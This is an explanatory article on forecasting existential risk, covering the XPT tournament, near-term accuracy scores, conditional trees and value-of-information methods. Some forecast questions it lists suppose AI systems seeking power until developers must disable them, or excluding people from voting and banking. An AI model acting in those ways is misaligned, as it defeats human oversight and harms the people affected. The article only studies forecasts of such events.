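The figures for AI and nuclear war come from experts on those subjects, and there were only about ten nuclear experts.

Experts thought a catastrophe about twice as likely as superforecasters did, and extinction six times as likely. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe is a rough method, but it suggests that superforecasters expected about one catastrophe in nine to end in extinction, while experts expected nearly one in three. Much of their overall disagreement therefore concerned how well humanity would recover from a catastrophe. For AI, the same calculation gives closer results, about one in five for superforecasters and one in four for experts,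 so the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe.

The experts and superforecasters also had fairly similar views about when AI would become powerful. For an AI system that had a long list of advanced capabilities, the experts' median year was 2046 and the superforecasters' was 2060. For an AI that had written three New York Times bestsellers, the years were 2038 and 2050. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and superforecasters gave only 2% to 3%. Karger thinks this difference helps explain the disagreement about risk. Someone can expect powerful AI and still expect regulators, companies and customers to adapt to it slowly.

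The institute found that participants who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. This might reflect a real connection between the risks, since AI could help someone design a pathogen, or a general belief that civilization is fragile, or plain pessimism. Karger sees no way to tell these explanations apart with the tournament's data.

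The people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The organisers had hoped that skill at this task would be an early sign of reliable long-range judgment, which would be a reason to trust the lower estimates. However, some of the pattern may result from how the estimates are distributed. Most estimates of extinction are close to zero and a few are very high, so the people furthest from the median are mostly those who see great danger. If they assume that others share some of their concern, they will predict the median badly whether or not they are right about the risk. Superforecasters also had an advantage because many of them already knew how other superforecasters think.

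### Four months of argument

The organisers had expected discussion to bring the groups closer together, but it mostly didn't. During the tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% among AI experts and from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times at the start.

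Even the change in the experts' forecasts may have had little to do with persuasion. Karger notes that AI safety was attracting more attention at the time, which could have reassured them. The change was also statistically significant only assuming that people forecast independently, and they had spent months talking to each other. Dropout makes the change even harder to interpret, because a group's median can fall without anyone changing their mind if the most worried members leave. About 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters left before the end, according to a commenter on the institute's announcement. Karger doubts that dropout affected the final numbers much, because those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts and those who left probably wouldn't have either.

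Karger followed the discussions as they happened and found their quality very uneven. In some, an expert would cite the estimates in *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. In better exchanges, someone pointed out a fact that another person had overlooked, and that person revised their forecast. Some participants later complained that replies took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details, and said they would have preferred a call. Karger now thinks the organisers should have asked fewer questions and given the debates more structure.

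### Less discipline, or a later danger?

The organisers' journal article, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offers a psychological explanation for the lack of persuasion. Participants may have been looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and doing so more freely when they were less at risk of an embarrassing result. If they had been carefully weighing faint clues about the distant future, each side should have learned something from the other. As evidence, the article reports that the participants most worried about AI were especially extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones, and that they overestimated how much long-range AI risk other participants saw.

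This explanation continues Tetlock's argument, from his early studies, that experts devoted to one big theory made poor five-year forecasts because feedback was distant. A simpler explanation for the pattern across horizons is that some people think AI will become dangerous only when it is far more capable than today's systems, so they make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. They may also think we are on the early part of a steep curve, which looks much like the early part of a shallow one. Both explanations predict the same forecasts, so the pattern isn't evidence for one over the other.

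Timing seems to explain some of the disagreement. Superforecasters gave extinction from AI a 0.0001% chance by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, which puts more than nine-tenths of the century's risk after 2050. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. Superforecasters then gave extinction a 1% chance by 2100 and 3% by 2200, while the 23 experts who answered gave 6% and 7%. The experts' estimate was therefore six times the superforecasters' for 2100, but only a little over twice theirs for 2200. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a follow-up study by the Forecasting Research Institute with different groups, reports that sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI within a thousand years, close to the 40% that worried participants gave.

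Forecasts about pandemics provide another check. If a distant deadline were enough to drive people apart, the groups should have diverged on that subject too. Clancy reproduces their median forecasts for a genetically engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Experts | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
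| Experts' forecast as a multiple of superforecasters' | 4.9 | 5.3 | 2.6 |

The gap grew from about 1 percentage point to more than 6, as it would for almost any two groups when the totals grow, but the relative gap was smallest for 2100. So the distance of the deadline can't be the whole explanation, although these figures compare whole groups rather than the most worried individuals.

The overestimates of other people's forecasts fit the psychological explanation better, since expecting a late danger gives nobody a reason to misjudge what others believe. But a reasonable person may treat their own opinion as a clue to what people with access to the same evidence think, which is the assumption behind the Bayesian truth serum. Someone who found the case for AI risk convincing would expect others to find it at least partly convincing. That expectation would be harder to defend after reading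 the other teams' forecasts.

Weak accountability would also affect both sides. A superforecaster who dismissed AI risk too quickly had no more reason to worry about being proved wrong in 2100 than an expert who exaggerated it. So even if the psychological explanation is right, it is a reason to distrust long-range forecasts in general and doesn't show that the high ones are wrong. Researchers could test the explanation by randomly assigning some forecasters to defend their long-range estimates before a critical panel. If accountability made the estimates less extreme, that would be much better evidence than a comparison of short-range and long-range forecasts, because the incentives for those also differed.

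### How the short-run forecasts turned out

The first results came in September 2025, when the institute scored the 38 questions that had resolved (Forecasting Research Institute, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). These questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

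Equal accuracy overall concealed different mistakes. Everyone underestimated progress in AI, but superforecasters did so by more. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students:

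| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters gave these outcomes 9.7% and experts gave them 24.6%. The four results weren't independent, because they all resulted from the same rapid improvement in language models. If they had been, multiplying the ratios between the two groups' probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Treating them as a single surprise would favour the experts by perhaps two or four to one. That is still much stronger evidence than humanity's survival to 2100 would provide, since the ratio would then be only 1.03, but it is evidence about how fast AI improves,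 not about whether AI will kill anyone.

Experts were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts also expected faster technical progress than superforecasters on AI, where their forecasts proved more accurate. Their AI results may therefore reflect greater optimism about technology as much as better knowledge.

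A sample of the educated public did much worse than either group. Their scores were 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, which would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Individual participants, however, did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Experts had lost to similar formulas in Tetlock's research of the 1980s and 1990s. The institute explains that many of the XPT questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such formulas predict both well.

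Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the same as moving from the middle of the field to the top sixth. This improvement was more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. The medians were probably somewhat more accurate than the no-change formula, though the evidence for this is weak. They did not beat the extended trend. For short-run forecasts, then, asking many people matters more than choosing between experts and superforecasters.

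### Does short-run accuracy identify whom to believe about 2100?

The most accurate short-run forecasters didn't agree about long-run risks, so their views couldn't resolve the disagreement. The institute compared people's short-run scores with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. In the 2024 interview, before the scores were available, Karger had predicted a similarly muddled picture. The organisers also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried. The two groups gave much the same short-run forecasts, so the results of those questions couldn't be used to tell which group was right.

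It would be a mistake to read the result as proof that short-run skill has no bearing on long-run judgment. With 169 people, the margin of error on a correlation near zero is about

1.96 / √(169 − 3) ≈ 0.15.

The data are therefore compatible with a weak relationship in either direction, or with a somewhat stronger one that the tournament's design made hard to detect.

One reason is that there were only 38 questions, and the outcomes of several were correlated. Someone who expected slow progress in language models would have done badly on three or four questions because of that one mistaken belief. Each score therefore depends a good deal on luck, which weakens its correlation with anything else.

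Another reason is that nearly everyone in the tournament was good at forecasting, at least compared with the public. Studying only superforecasters and specialists makes it hard to tell whether forecasting skill matters, just as studying only professional basketball players makes it hard to tell whether height helps.

These effects can add up. Suppose that short-run skill and estimates of AI risk had a correlation of 0.30 in the wider population, but that skill varied half as much among participants. The correlation among participants would be about 0.16. If luck also accounted for half of the variation in their scores, the measured correlation would fall to 0.11, and a study of this size would produce a statistically significant result less than a third of the time.

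The result rules out a strong relationship between these scores and these estimates, so the scores give a government official no basis for choosing between 0.38% and 3%. Accuracy on the AI questions alone might be a better guide than a score that also includes questions about hydrogen prices and bioweapons, but it would be based on even fewer outcomes.

### What the 2030 questions could add

The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. The forecasts will be about eight years old by then, much older than those on which superforecasters earned their reputation. Several of the questions concern AI's effects on society, which may be closer to the causes of a catastrophe than test scores are. Examples include labor force participation in wealthy countries and the share of US output from software and information services. Others cover global temperature and public health emergencies with at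 least 10,000 deaths. Both groups expected about two such emergencies by 2030.

Perhaps the most revealing question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would shift the odds towards the experts by a factor of nine, while a "no" would shift them towards the superforecasters by a factor of only 0.99/0.91, or about 1.09, because both groups thought "no" was much more likely. A "yes" would settle the argument about timing but not the one about danger. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters who assumed that such AI would arrive by 2070 still gave extinction by 2100 a much lower chance than the experts did.

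More resolved questions will also reduce the role of luck in each person's score. But the number of people who made forecasts in 2022 is fixed, so the margin of error on any correlation will stay at about 0.15. Even if scores measured skill perfectly, the study would detect the hypothetical correlation of 0.16 only about half the time. Future tournaments could help more by recruiting many more people, with a wider range of ability, and by choosing questions on which the worried and the unworried disagree.

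### Whether these probabilities should inform policy

Some decisions depend heavily on which group a policy-maker believes. Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy, used the XPT forecasts to ask whether speeding up science does more good than harm, given that it might also help terrorists to engineer viruses. Clancy calculated that the experts' forecasts imply an annual risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, faster science is not worth the risk if humanity's long-run future is valued at more than 100 years of present welfare, using the experts' numbers, but that threshold is vastly higher using the superforecasters'. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the later near-term scores give no general reason to prefer them.

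The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not rely on either set of numbers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued with a new preface in October 2026) argues that no estimate of existential risk from AI is based on a validated method. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual substitutes, such as the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution, uninformative about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster could also calculate the risk from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroids, but nobody has such a theory of AI and society. That leaves subjective estimates, which may be only guesses even though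 their precision makes them look authoritative.

Their objection is partly about political legitimacy. Restricting the release of open AI models burdens people who want to use them, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe a government that does this owes those people a justification they could reasonably accept. They don't oppose forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's panel on AI progress.

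The XPT offers some evidence for their view. Experts and superforecasters gave the same 0.004% chance of extinction from natural causes, which have left geological and astronomical records, but disagreed about eightfold on AI, which has no such record. A survey of the public is more troubling. Several hundred people gave median chances of extinction by 2100 of 5% from any cause and 2% from AI, between the medians of the experts and the superforecasters. The organisers then showed the same people a list of known small probabilities, such as the chance of dying from a lightning strike, and the medians fell to one in 15 million for any cause and one in 30 million for AI. When the organisers removed the smallest examples from the list, several people chose the smallest one that remained. Experts and superforecasters have more practice with probabilities and would probably change their answers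 less, but the organisers had not tested them as of the 2024 interview.

Karger answers that policymakers already rely on forecasts, whether or not they state them. When Congress holds a hearing on the dangers of AI, it assumes that the risk is large enough to deserve one. Putting a number on that assumption lets others see it and dispute it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make a similar assumption when they observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. The obvious reason is that an invasion seems extremely unlikely.

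This is a good reply to anyone who thinks governments can avoid judging how likely a danger is, but a weaker defence of any particular estimate. An explicit guess can be as wrong as an implicit one, and people may trust it more than they should. Karger accepts much of this and warns that the true risk may lie outside the range between the two groups' estimates. Karger thinks the best use of the estimates is to run an analysis with each group's numbers and see whether the conclusion changes. The conclusion of Clancy's analysis does change, which Karger would take as a reason to be less confident in it.

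Other decisions may be less sensitive. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an additional $10,000 among efforts to reduce different existential risks. Experts and superforecasters both gave the largest share to AI.

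## Choosing short-run questions that bear on long-run risk

Before the XPT, its organisers asked experts to comment on draft questions. The comments improved the questions but didn't show which would be most informative about extinction, according to *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), which describes the same institute's later attempt to do better. Organisers must choose short-run questions decades before anyone knows the long-run answer, so they have to estimate in advance how informative each question will be. Every method they have tried relies on asking people what they expect.

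### Signs of a fourth industrial revolution

In 2015, Tetlock told an audience that the limits of prediction were no reason to stop looking for early warning signs of larger scenarios. One such scenario was a "fourth industrial revolution", in which rapid progress in AI disrupts white-collar work by about 2040. Also in 2015, experts nominated a cluster of questions about events that were meant to correlate with this scenario but not with one another.

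Karger and colleagues show three of the resulting indicators. Tetlock (2016) listed five in *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious*, a set of slides:

| Indicator | Deadline | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a computer program, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol | 2016 | Yes, by four games to one |
| Driverless Uber cars operate in Las Vegas | 2017 | No |
| IBM's Watson system beats the best medical diagnostician | 2017 | No |
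| Software automates half of accounting jobs | 2020 | No |
| The robotics industry exceeds $155 billion | 2020 | Depends on what counts as robotics |

AlphaGo had already won when Tetlock presented the slides in June 2016. In the later *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, the deadlines for Uber and Watson had moved to 2018, which did not change the answers. He said AlphaGo's victory had made the larger scenario "a little bit" more likely. Taking the indicators together, he thought the future was arriving more slowly than some people had expected in 2015.

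The Uber question shows how precise wording can make a question less relevant. In 2018, people in Las Vegas could pay for a ride in a self-driving car, but they booked it through Lyft, and a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Naming one company and one city made the question easy to resolve, but also made the answer depend on that company's fortunes. The accounting question had a different weakness. Tetlock pointed out that Congress has some control over how much work accountants have. A simpler tax code could eliminate many of their jobs without any progress in AI.

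Nobody can say yet whether the cluster pointed in the right direction, because the scenario's deadline is still many years away. But Tetlock's interim reading has held up poorly. By 2025, AI had progressed faster than both experts and superforecasters in the XPT had predicted, mostly because of large language models, which none of the five indicators covered. Requiring that indicators not overlap keeps people from counting the same evidence twice, but it doesn't ensure that the indicators cover the route the technology eventually takes.

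### Combining several indicators

The fireside chat includes another cluster, on whether autonomous robotic warfare would be widespread by 2025. Experts gave each indicator a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the event is if the scenario is coming than if it isn't. They gave 2.5 to the humanoid robot Atlas completing an army navigation course without a tether by 2020, and 2.0 to an unmanned combat aircraft beating a human pilot in a simulated dogfight by the same year.

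Suppose someone started with a 10% chance of widespread robotic warfare, or odds of 1 to 9. If both events happened and were otherwise unrelated, the odds would become 5 to 9 (1 × 2.5 × 2.0 = 5), or a 36% chance. If the two events always occurred together, the second would add no information and the chance would be 22%. This is why the experts had to avoid indicators that overlap.

Indicators that fail to happen also count as evidence. Suppose that Atlas didn't complete its course, and that the experts had given it a 50% chance of doing so if the scenario was coming and 20% if it wasn't. Failure would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. In August 2020, an AI pilot beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated dogfight organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Together, that result and Atlas's failure would raise the original 10% to only 12%.

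The method depends on likelihood ratios that experts estimated using their judgment. Tetlock didn't claim that the ratios were correct, and said that experts are very good at generating questions but may be less good at answering them. Estimating a likelihood ratio means answering a question, so the method relies on experts for the task at which Tetlock thinks they may be weaker.

The organisers also need to define the scenario more clearly, by saying how many weapons make robotic warfare "widespread" and how little human control makes it "autonomous". Otherwise, people who agree about every event up to 2025 could still disagree about whether the scenario came true.

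### Conditional trees and the Evidence Ratio

A question cluster only has to correlate with the long-run outcome, while a conditional tree must also put the events in order and state how each one changes the probability of those that follow. Karger and colleagues consider trees much harder to build. They propose that teams first practise on games such as Battleship, where researchers can compare a team's questions with the best possible ones. Each team would then design its own tree, trying to include every important path to catastrophe without adding so many branches that forecasters lose track of them.

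Their example concerns the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. The tree splits first on whether AI scores above 70% by 2030 on APPS, a collection of programming problems, and then on whether the world economy grows by more than 15% in a year by 2045.

| AI passes 70% on APPS by 2030? | Growth above 15% by 2045? | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (50%) | Yes (45%) | 20% |
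| Yes (50%) | No (55%) | 8% |
| No (50%) | Yes (10%) | 5% |
| No (50%) | No (90%) | 1% |

Let A be passing the coding test and X the catastrophe. Averaging over the two possibilities for growth gives

p(X | A) = 0.45 × 0.20 + 0.55 × 0.08 = 13.4%

p(X | not A) = 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 1.4%.

Since A has a 50% chance, the overall probability is 7.4%. Learning the result of the coding test would almost double that estimate or cut it by four-fifths.

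The comparison tree starts with whether the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series. Fast growth then has a 15% chance either way, and catastrophe has a 15% chance with fast growth and 8% without. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.08, or about 9%, whatever the Red Sox do. (The two trees imply different overall risks, so they can't both describe the same forecaster, but the numbers are only illustrations.)

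To compare possible first branches, Karger and colleagues propose asking a panel of superforecasters for their conditional probabilities and calculating an Evidence Ratio:

Evidence Ratio = |mean p(X | A) − mean p(X | not A)| / (ε + average spread).

The average spread is the mean of the standard deviations of the panel's forecasts on the two branches, and ε is a constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the panel's averages match the AI tree, and its forecasts have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points if AI passes the test and 1 point if it doesn't. Ignoring ε, the ratio is 12/3, or 4. For the baseball question, the ratio is zero apart from random variation. Good questions therefore produce a large difference between the branches' average forecasts and little disagreement among forecasters within each branch.

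Rewarding agreement makes sense if the purpose is to settle arguments, but it can give a useful indicator a low score when forecasters start far apart. For example, one forecaster might raise their estimate of the risk from 0.2% to 1% if an event happened, and another might raise theirs from 2% to 10%. Both think the event would multiply the risk by five. Their averages are 1.1% and 5.5%, the average spread is 2.7 points, and the Evidence Ratio is only 1.6. If both had gone from 1.1% to 5.5%, the spread would be zero, and only ε would keep the ratio finite. Karger and colleagues say the ratio is mainly for comparing branches of the same question, which reduces the problem because the forecasters' initial disagreement affects all the candidates.

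They also want to collect the forecasts through reciprocal scoring, which rewards agreement. That reward could narrow the spread and raise the ratio even if nobody had learned anything about the question.

If two teams produce similar trees, Karger and colleagues expect the teams to be able to merge them through discussion. If the trees are very different, researchers can collect forecasts on both and keep the one with the higher ratio. Karger and colleagues also suggest an experiment to test whether this approach matters to policy-makers. Some policy-makers would see forecasts from high-ratio trees, and others an assortment of questions from public forecasting sites. They expect the first group to change their views faster.

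### When an indicator resolves early

In 2022, Karger and colleagues treated the coding threshold as an even bet for 2030. AI has since improved at programming so quickly that the answer is no longer in serious doubt. The length of research-like tasks that AI systems can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND.

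Forecasters who treat the coding test as passed would, under the tree, raise the chance of catastrophe from 7.4% to 13.4%. The tree's only other branch concerns economic growth by 2045, so they would then have no indicator left that resolves within a few years.

How early AI passes is also evidence, but the tree doesn't capture it, because its question resolves the same way whether AI passes several years early or on the last day of 2029. Asking about several scores and dates would preserve this information, although it would add branches to a tree that is supposed to stay small.

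Passing may also be weaker evidence than it seemed in advance. The tree's first branch is AI being "strong at software engineering", and the APPS score is only a proxy for that. Sarma and colleagues describe how such scores lose their meaning when developers aim for them or when test questions end up in the training data. On MMLU, one of the tests XPT participants had to forecast, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. But researchers found that GPT-4 could guess a missing MMLU answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions before.

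A forecaster who had promised to move to 13.4% could therefore reasonably hesitate, but someone who didn't want to change their mind could give the same reason. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking forecasters beforehand what would make them disregard a positive result.

### Weighing probability against impact

The Evidence Ratio doesn't depend on how likely A is. A question about a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would therefore score highly, even though Karger and colleagues use it as an example of an event too unlikely to be worth asking about.

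McCaslin and colleagues combine an event's probability and its impact in a measure called value of information, or VOI. It is the amount by which a person expects the answer to one question to change their forecast on another. There are several ways to write this as a formula. The simplest is the average size of the change:

VOI = p(A) × |p(X | A) − p(X)| + p(not A) × |p(X | not A) − p(X)|.

The two terms are always equal, because a consistent forecaster can't expect their forecast to move in a particular direction. For example, a large chance of a small decrease has to offset a small chance of a large increase.

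For example, suppose the chance of extinction from nuclear war is 0.1%. The table compares the attack on Tokyo, a naval clash in the South China Sea that kills a few people, and an imaginary event between these two extremes.

| Event | Chance of the event | Extinction risk if it happens | Average change in percentage points | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Tokyo | 0.001% | 10% | 0.0002 | 0.01% |
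| Naval clash | 5% | 0.12% | 0.002 | 0.0002% |
| Intermediate event | 30% | 0.2% | 0.06 | 0.04% |

The last column squares each change before averaging and then divides by p(X) × (1 − p(X)), the highest score any question could get. By average change, the naval clash is ten times as informative as the attack on Tokyo, but squaring gives so much weight to large updates that the attack scores nearly fifty times as high as the clash. The intermediate event scores higher than both under either formula, so it is a better question for almost any purpose.

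Question writers can often move a question toward this middle range by adjusting a threshold. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives an example from the IARPA tournament, which asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Compared with a threshold of 100 deaths, a threshold of one made the event likely enough to produce an informative score, but also made it a weaker sign of war.

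### The conditional-trees study

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues tried the method on AI risk. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Participants first gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then described a series of warning signs, usually at three dates before 2100, and said how much each one would change their estimate. Each sign had to have at least a 10% chance of occurring, either outright or conditional on an earlier sign. The researchers promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

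The experts interviewed were more worried about extinction than those in the XPT. Thirteen of the 21 put the chance of extinction above 10% and only one put it below 1%, while the median AI expert in the XPT put it at 3%. This difference matters less than it would in an opinion survey, because the interviews were meant to find good questions.

Participants' ideas were often too vague to use as tournament questions, so a team at the institute rewrote them. One proposed warning sign was that AI systems would begin to exclude people from ordinary life. The finished question resolves "yes" if, by 2030, AI systems in any country do any of several things, such as freezing assets in a way that affects 1% of the population for more than a year or preventing 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. This precision makes the question resolvable, but a government that used AI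 to exclude 4% of its voters would not count. The team also adjusted thresholds when an answer looked too certain.

The interviews produced 75 questions, too many to study carefully. To filter them, eight superforecasters, all of whom put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, spent about a minute on each. They then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question and on popular questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The survey checked their answers for consistency. For example, someone who gives extinction a 1% chance can't also give a warning sign a 20% chance and extinction a 10% chance if that sign occurs, because those two estimates imply at least a 2% chance of extinction.

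McCaslin and colleagues express each VOI score as a percentage of the maximum, which they interpret as the share of a person's uncertainty that the question can be expected to resolve. These were the average scores of the five best questions from each source:

| From the interviews | Score | From forecasting sites | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | Researchers succeed in aligning superhuman AI | 0.28% |
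| AI excludes many people from voting, banking or similar activities | 3.55% | A computer passes a well-known version of the Turing test | 0.27% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Brain emulation | 0.23% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | AI matches human intelligence | 0.14% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 1.37% | Restrictions on computing power | 0.13% |

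Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten questions from the forecasting sites. Interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites (p = 0.025). For 2050 to 2070, the interview questions were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 40% of the interview questions concerned AI alignment or harm caused by AI, compared with 19% of those from the sites. The sites' questions were more often about how fast AI would improve.

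The comparison exaggerates the advantage of interviewing experts. McCaslin and colleagues selected most of the interview questions for their expected informativeness, partly using quick estimates from the same eight superforecasters who later scored them. They selected the site questions for popularity, and people may follow a question because they care about the answer itself. To check the effect of the filter, they also kept two randomly chosen interview questions from the lower half of the rankings. These came 13th and 20th out of 23, close to the site questions. Two questions are very little evidence, but they suggest that much of the benefit came from discarding weaker questions.

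The filter was also unreliable. It eliminated the question about large-scale deaths, which got the highest score when the researchers restored it for a later survey.

That question's high score is less encouraging than it looks, because almost everyone already knows that mass deaths caused by AI, followed by a weak response, would be a bad sign. The question also has a deadline of 2050 and would give no warning of the first disaster. The question about deep-learning revenue is much closer to what an ordinary tournament could include, but it scored about a quarter as high.

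With only eight respondents, one person's opinion can also determine an average. McCaslin and colleagues say this happened with the question about exclusion from voting and banking and with many other high-scoring questions. At least one respondent expected to learn little or nothing from each question. The researchers warn readers not to put much weight on the rankings.

Even the best question would leave about 94% of the uncertainty unresolved. Several questions together should do better, but their scores can't be added if the questions overlap. To find out how much they overlapped, the researchers asked the superforecasters for the chance of extinction under every combination of answers to four questions. That required 16 estimates from each person, and ten questions would require 1,024.

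A VOI score also measures how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they would or should. If forecasters wrongly believe that AI revenue is unrelated to danger, a question about it will score zero even if it is an excellent indicator. The 2030 results will at least show whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would.

McCaslin and colleagues describe the process as labour-intensive and suggest using language models to generate or filter questions. A model could produce thousands of candidates with little effort and check each for a deadline, a clear threshold and a public source of data. These checks all concern rigor. Relevance is harder to automate because no data set records which indicators preceded an AI catastrophe. A system that keeps only the questions it can easily check might therefore produce many resolvable questions with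 little bearing on long-run risk, and researchers would still need people's conditional forecasts to judge a model's choices.

### Which questions experts consider feasible

An earlier survey had asked which research on AI forecasting was both important and feasible. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, collected research questions from 15 specialists, 12 of whom then rated them from 1 to 5. The table shows a selection:

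| Research question | Importance | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| How can researchers best validate forecasts of AI progress? | 4.62 | 3.84 |
| Which questions matter for practical, near-term decisions? | 4.48 | 3.83 |
| What are the most plausible paths to transformative AI? | 4.20 | 2.83 |
| How effective can long-term forecasting of AI progress be? | 4.10 | 2.13 |
| How should researchers combine and report measures of progress? | 4.09 | 4.31 |
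| Average of all questions | 3.83 | 3.35 |

The specialists rated the question about long-term forecasting the least feasible of all, though above average in importance. They rated finding ways to validate forecasts, for example against near-term progress, the most important. Across the whole list, importance and feasibility had a weak positive correlation of about 0.3, so the apparent trade-off between rigor and relevance was not a general pattern. The specialists thus saw plenty of important work that researchers could do, and the trade-off was sharpest for questions about the distant future.

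The ratings measure the trade-off only indirectly, because "feasibility" referred to doing the research, not to resolving a forecast. No question had more than 11 ratings, and some had only seven.

The specialists also rated the importance of research methods. They rated identifying clear and effective forecasting targets (4.29) above forecasting tournaments (2.99), which fell well below the average of 3.64. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite criteria from Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, for choosing targets. A good target has an unambiguous answer, has a reasonable chance of occurring soon, and gives decision-makers useful information about progress. Karger and colleagues later gave similar advice.

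Their paper also describes a famous successful forecast that met only some of these criteria. In a 1995 textbook, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a computer would surpass Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997. The ratings were easy to extrapolate because they had a long, steady record. But the program that beat Kasparov could do little except play chess, so forecasting its victory was a poor guide to when AI would transform the economy.

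### Milestones closer to the danger

Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones between today's systems and artificial general intelligence. They warn that someone who forecasts next year's AI test scores well may still be poor at forecasting when AI will match people at most work. Questions about milestones reduce that problem but don't remove it, because they can be scored and are closer to what policy-makers want to know. Sarma and colleagues used language models to draft most of their report, then checked and revised it.

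Two of the events proposed as reasons for governments to reconsider their plans would also make good forecasting tournament questions. One is an AI system completing a several-week software project without human help, and the other is AI doing more than half of AI research. If AI can speed up its own development, the second event may be much closer to the source of danger than a high score on programming exercises.

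It is also much harder to verify. Sarma and colleagues note that the best evidence, such as records of who or what wrote each piece of code, belongs to the companies developing AI. Much of what outsiders know comes from those companies' researchers, who have reasons to emphasise AI's contribution. If progress accelerates inside a laboratory before the laboratory releases any products, public data might not show the acceleration until later. A tournament could resolve the question by whether a company announces that AI does half of its research, but the answer would then depend partly on what the company wanted people to believe.

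Public tests are easier to check but may not last long enough. Leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues, who favour tests that keep some questions secret or replace them every month. These measures make cheating harder but complicate forecasting, because a score of 70% in 2029 may not mean the same as 70% on today's version. If an independent group keeps testing new systems in the same way, organisers could instead ask how long a task AI can complete on its own, which has no fixed ceiling.

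## Would short-run results change long-run forecasts?

In two projects, FRI has asked people how much short-run results would change their forecasts of a larger risk. One project was about existential catastrophe caused by AI, and the other was about epidemics that AI might help someone cause. AI passed one of the tests in the second project within months of the survey, which provides a little evidence about how people respond to an actual result.

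### Eight weeks of structured argument

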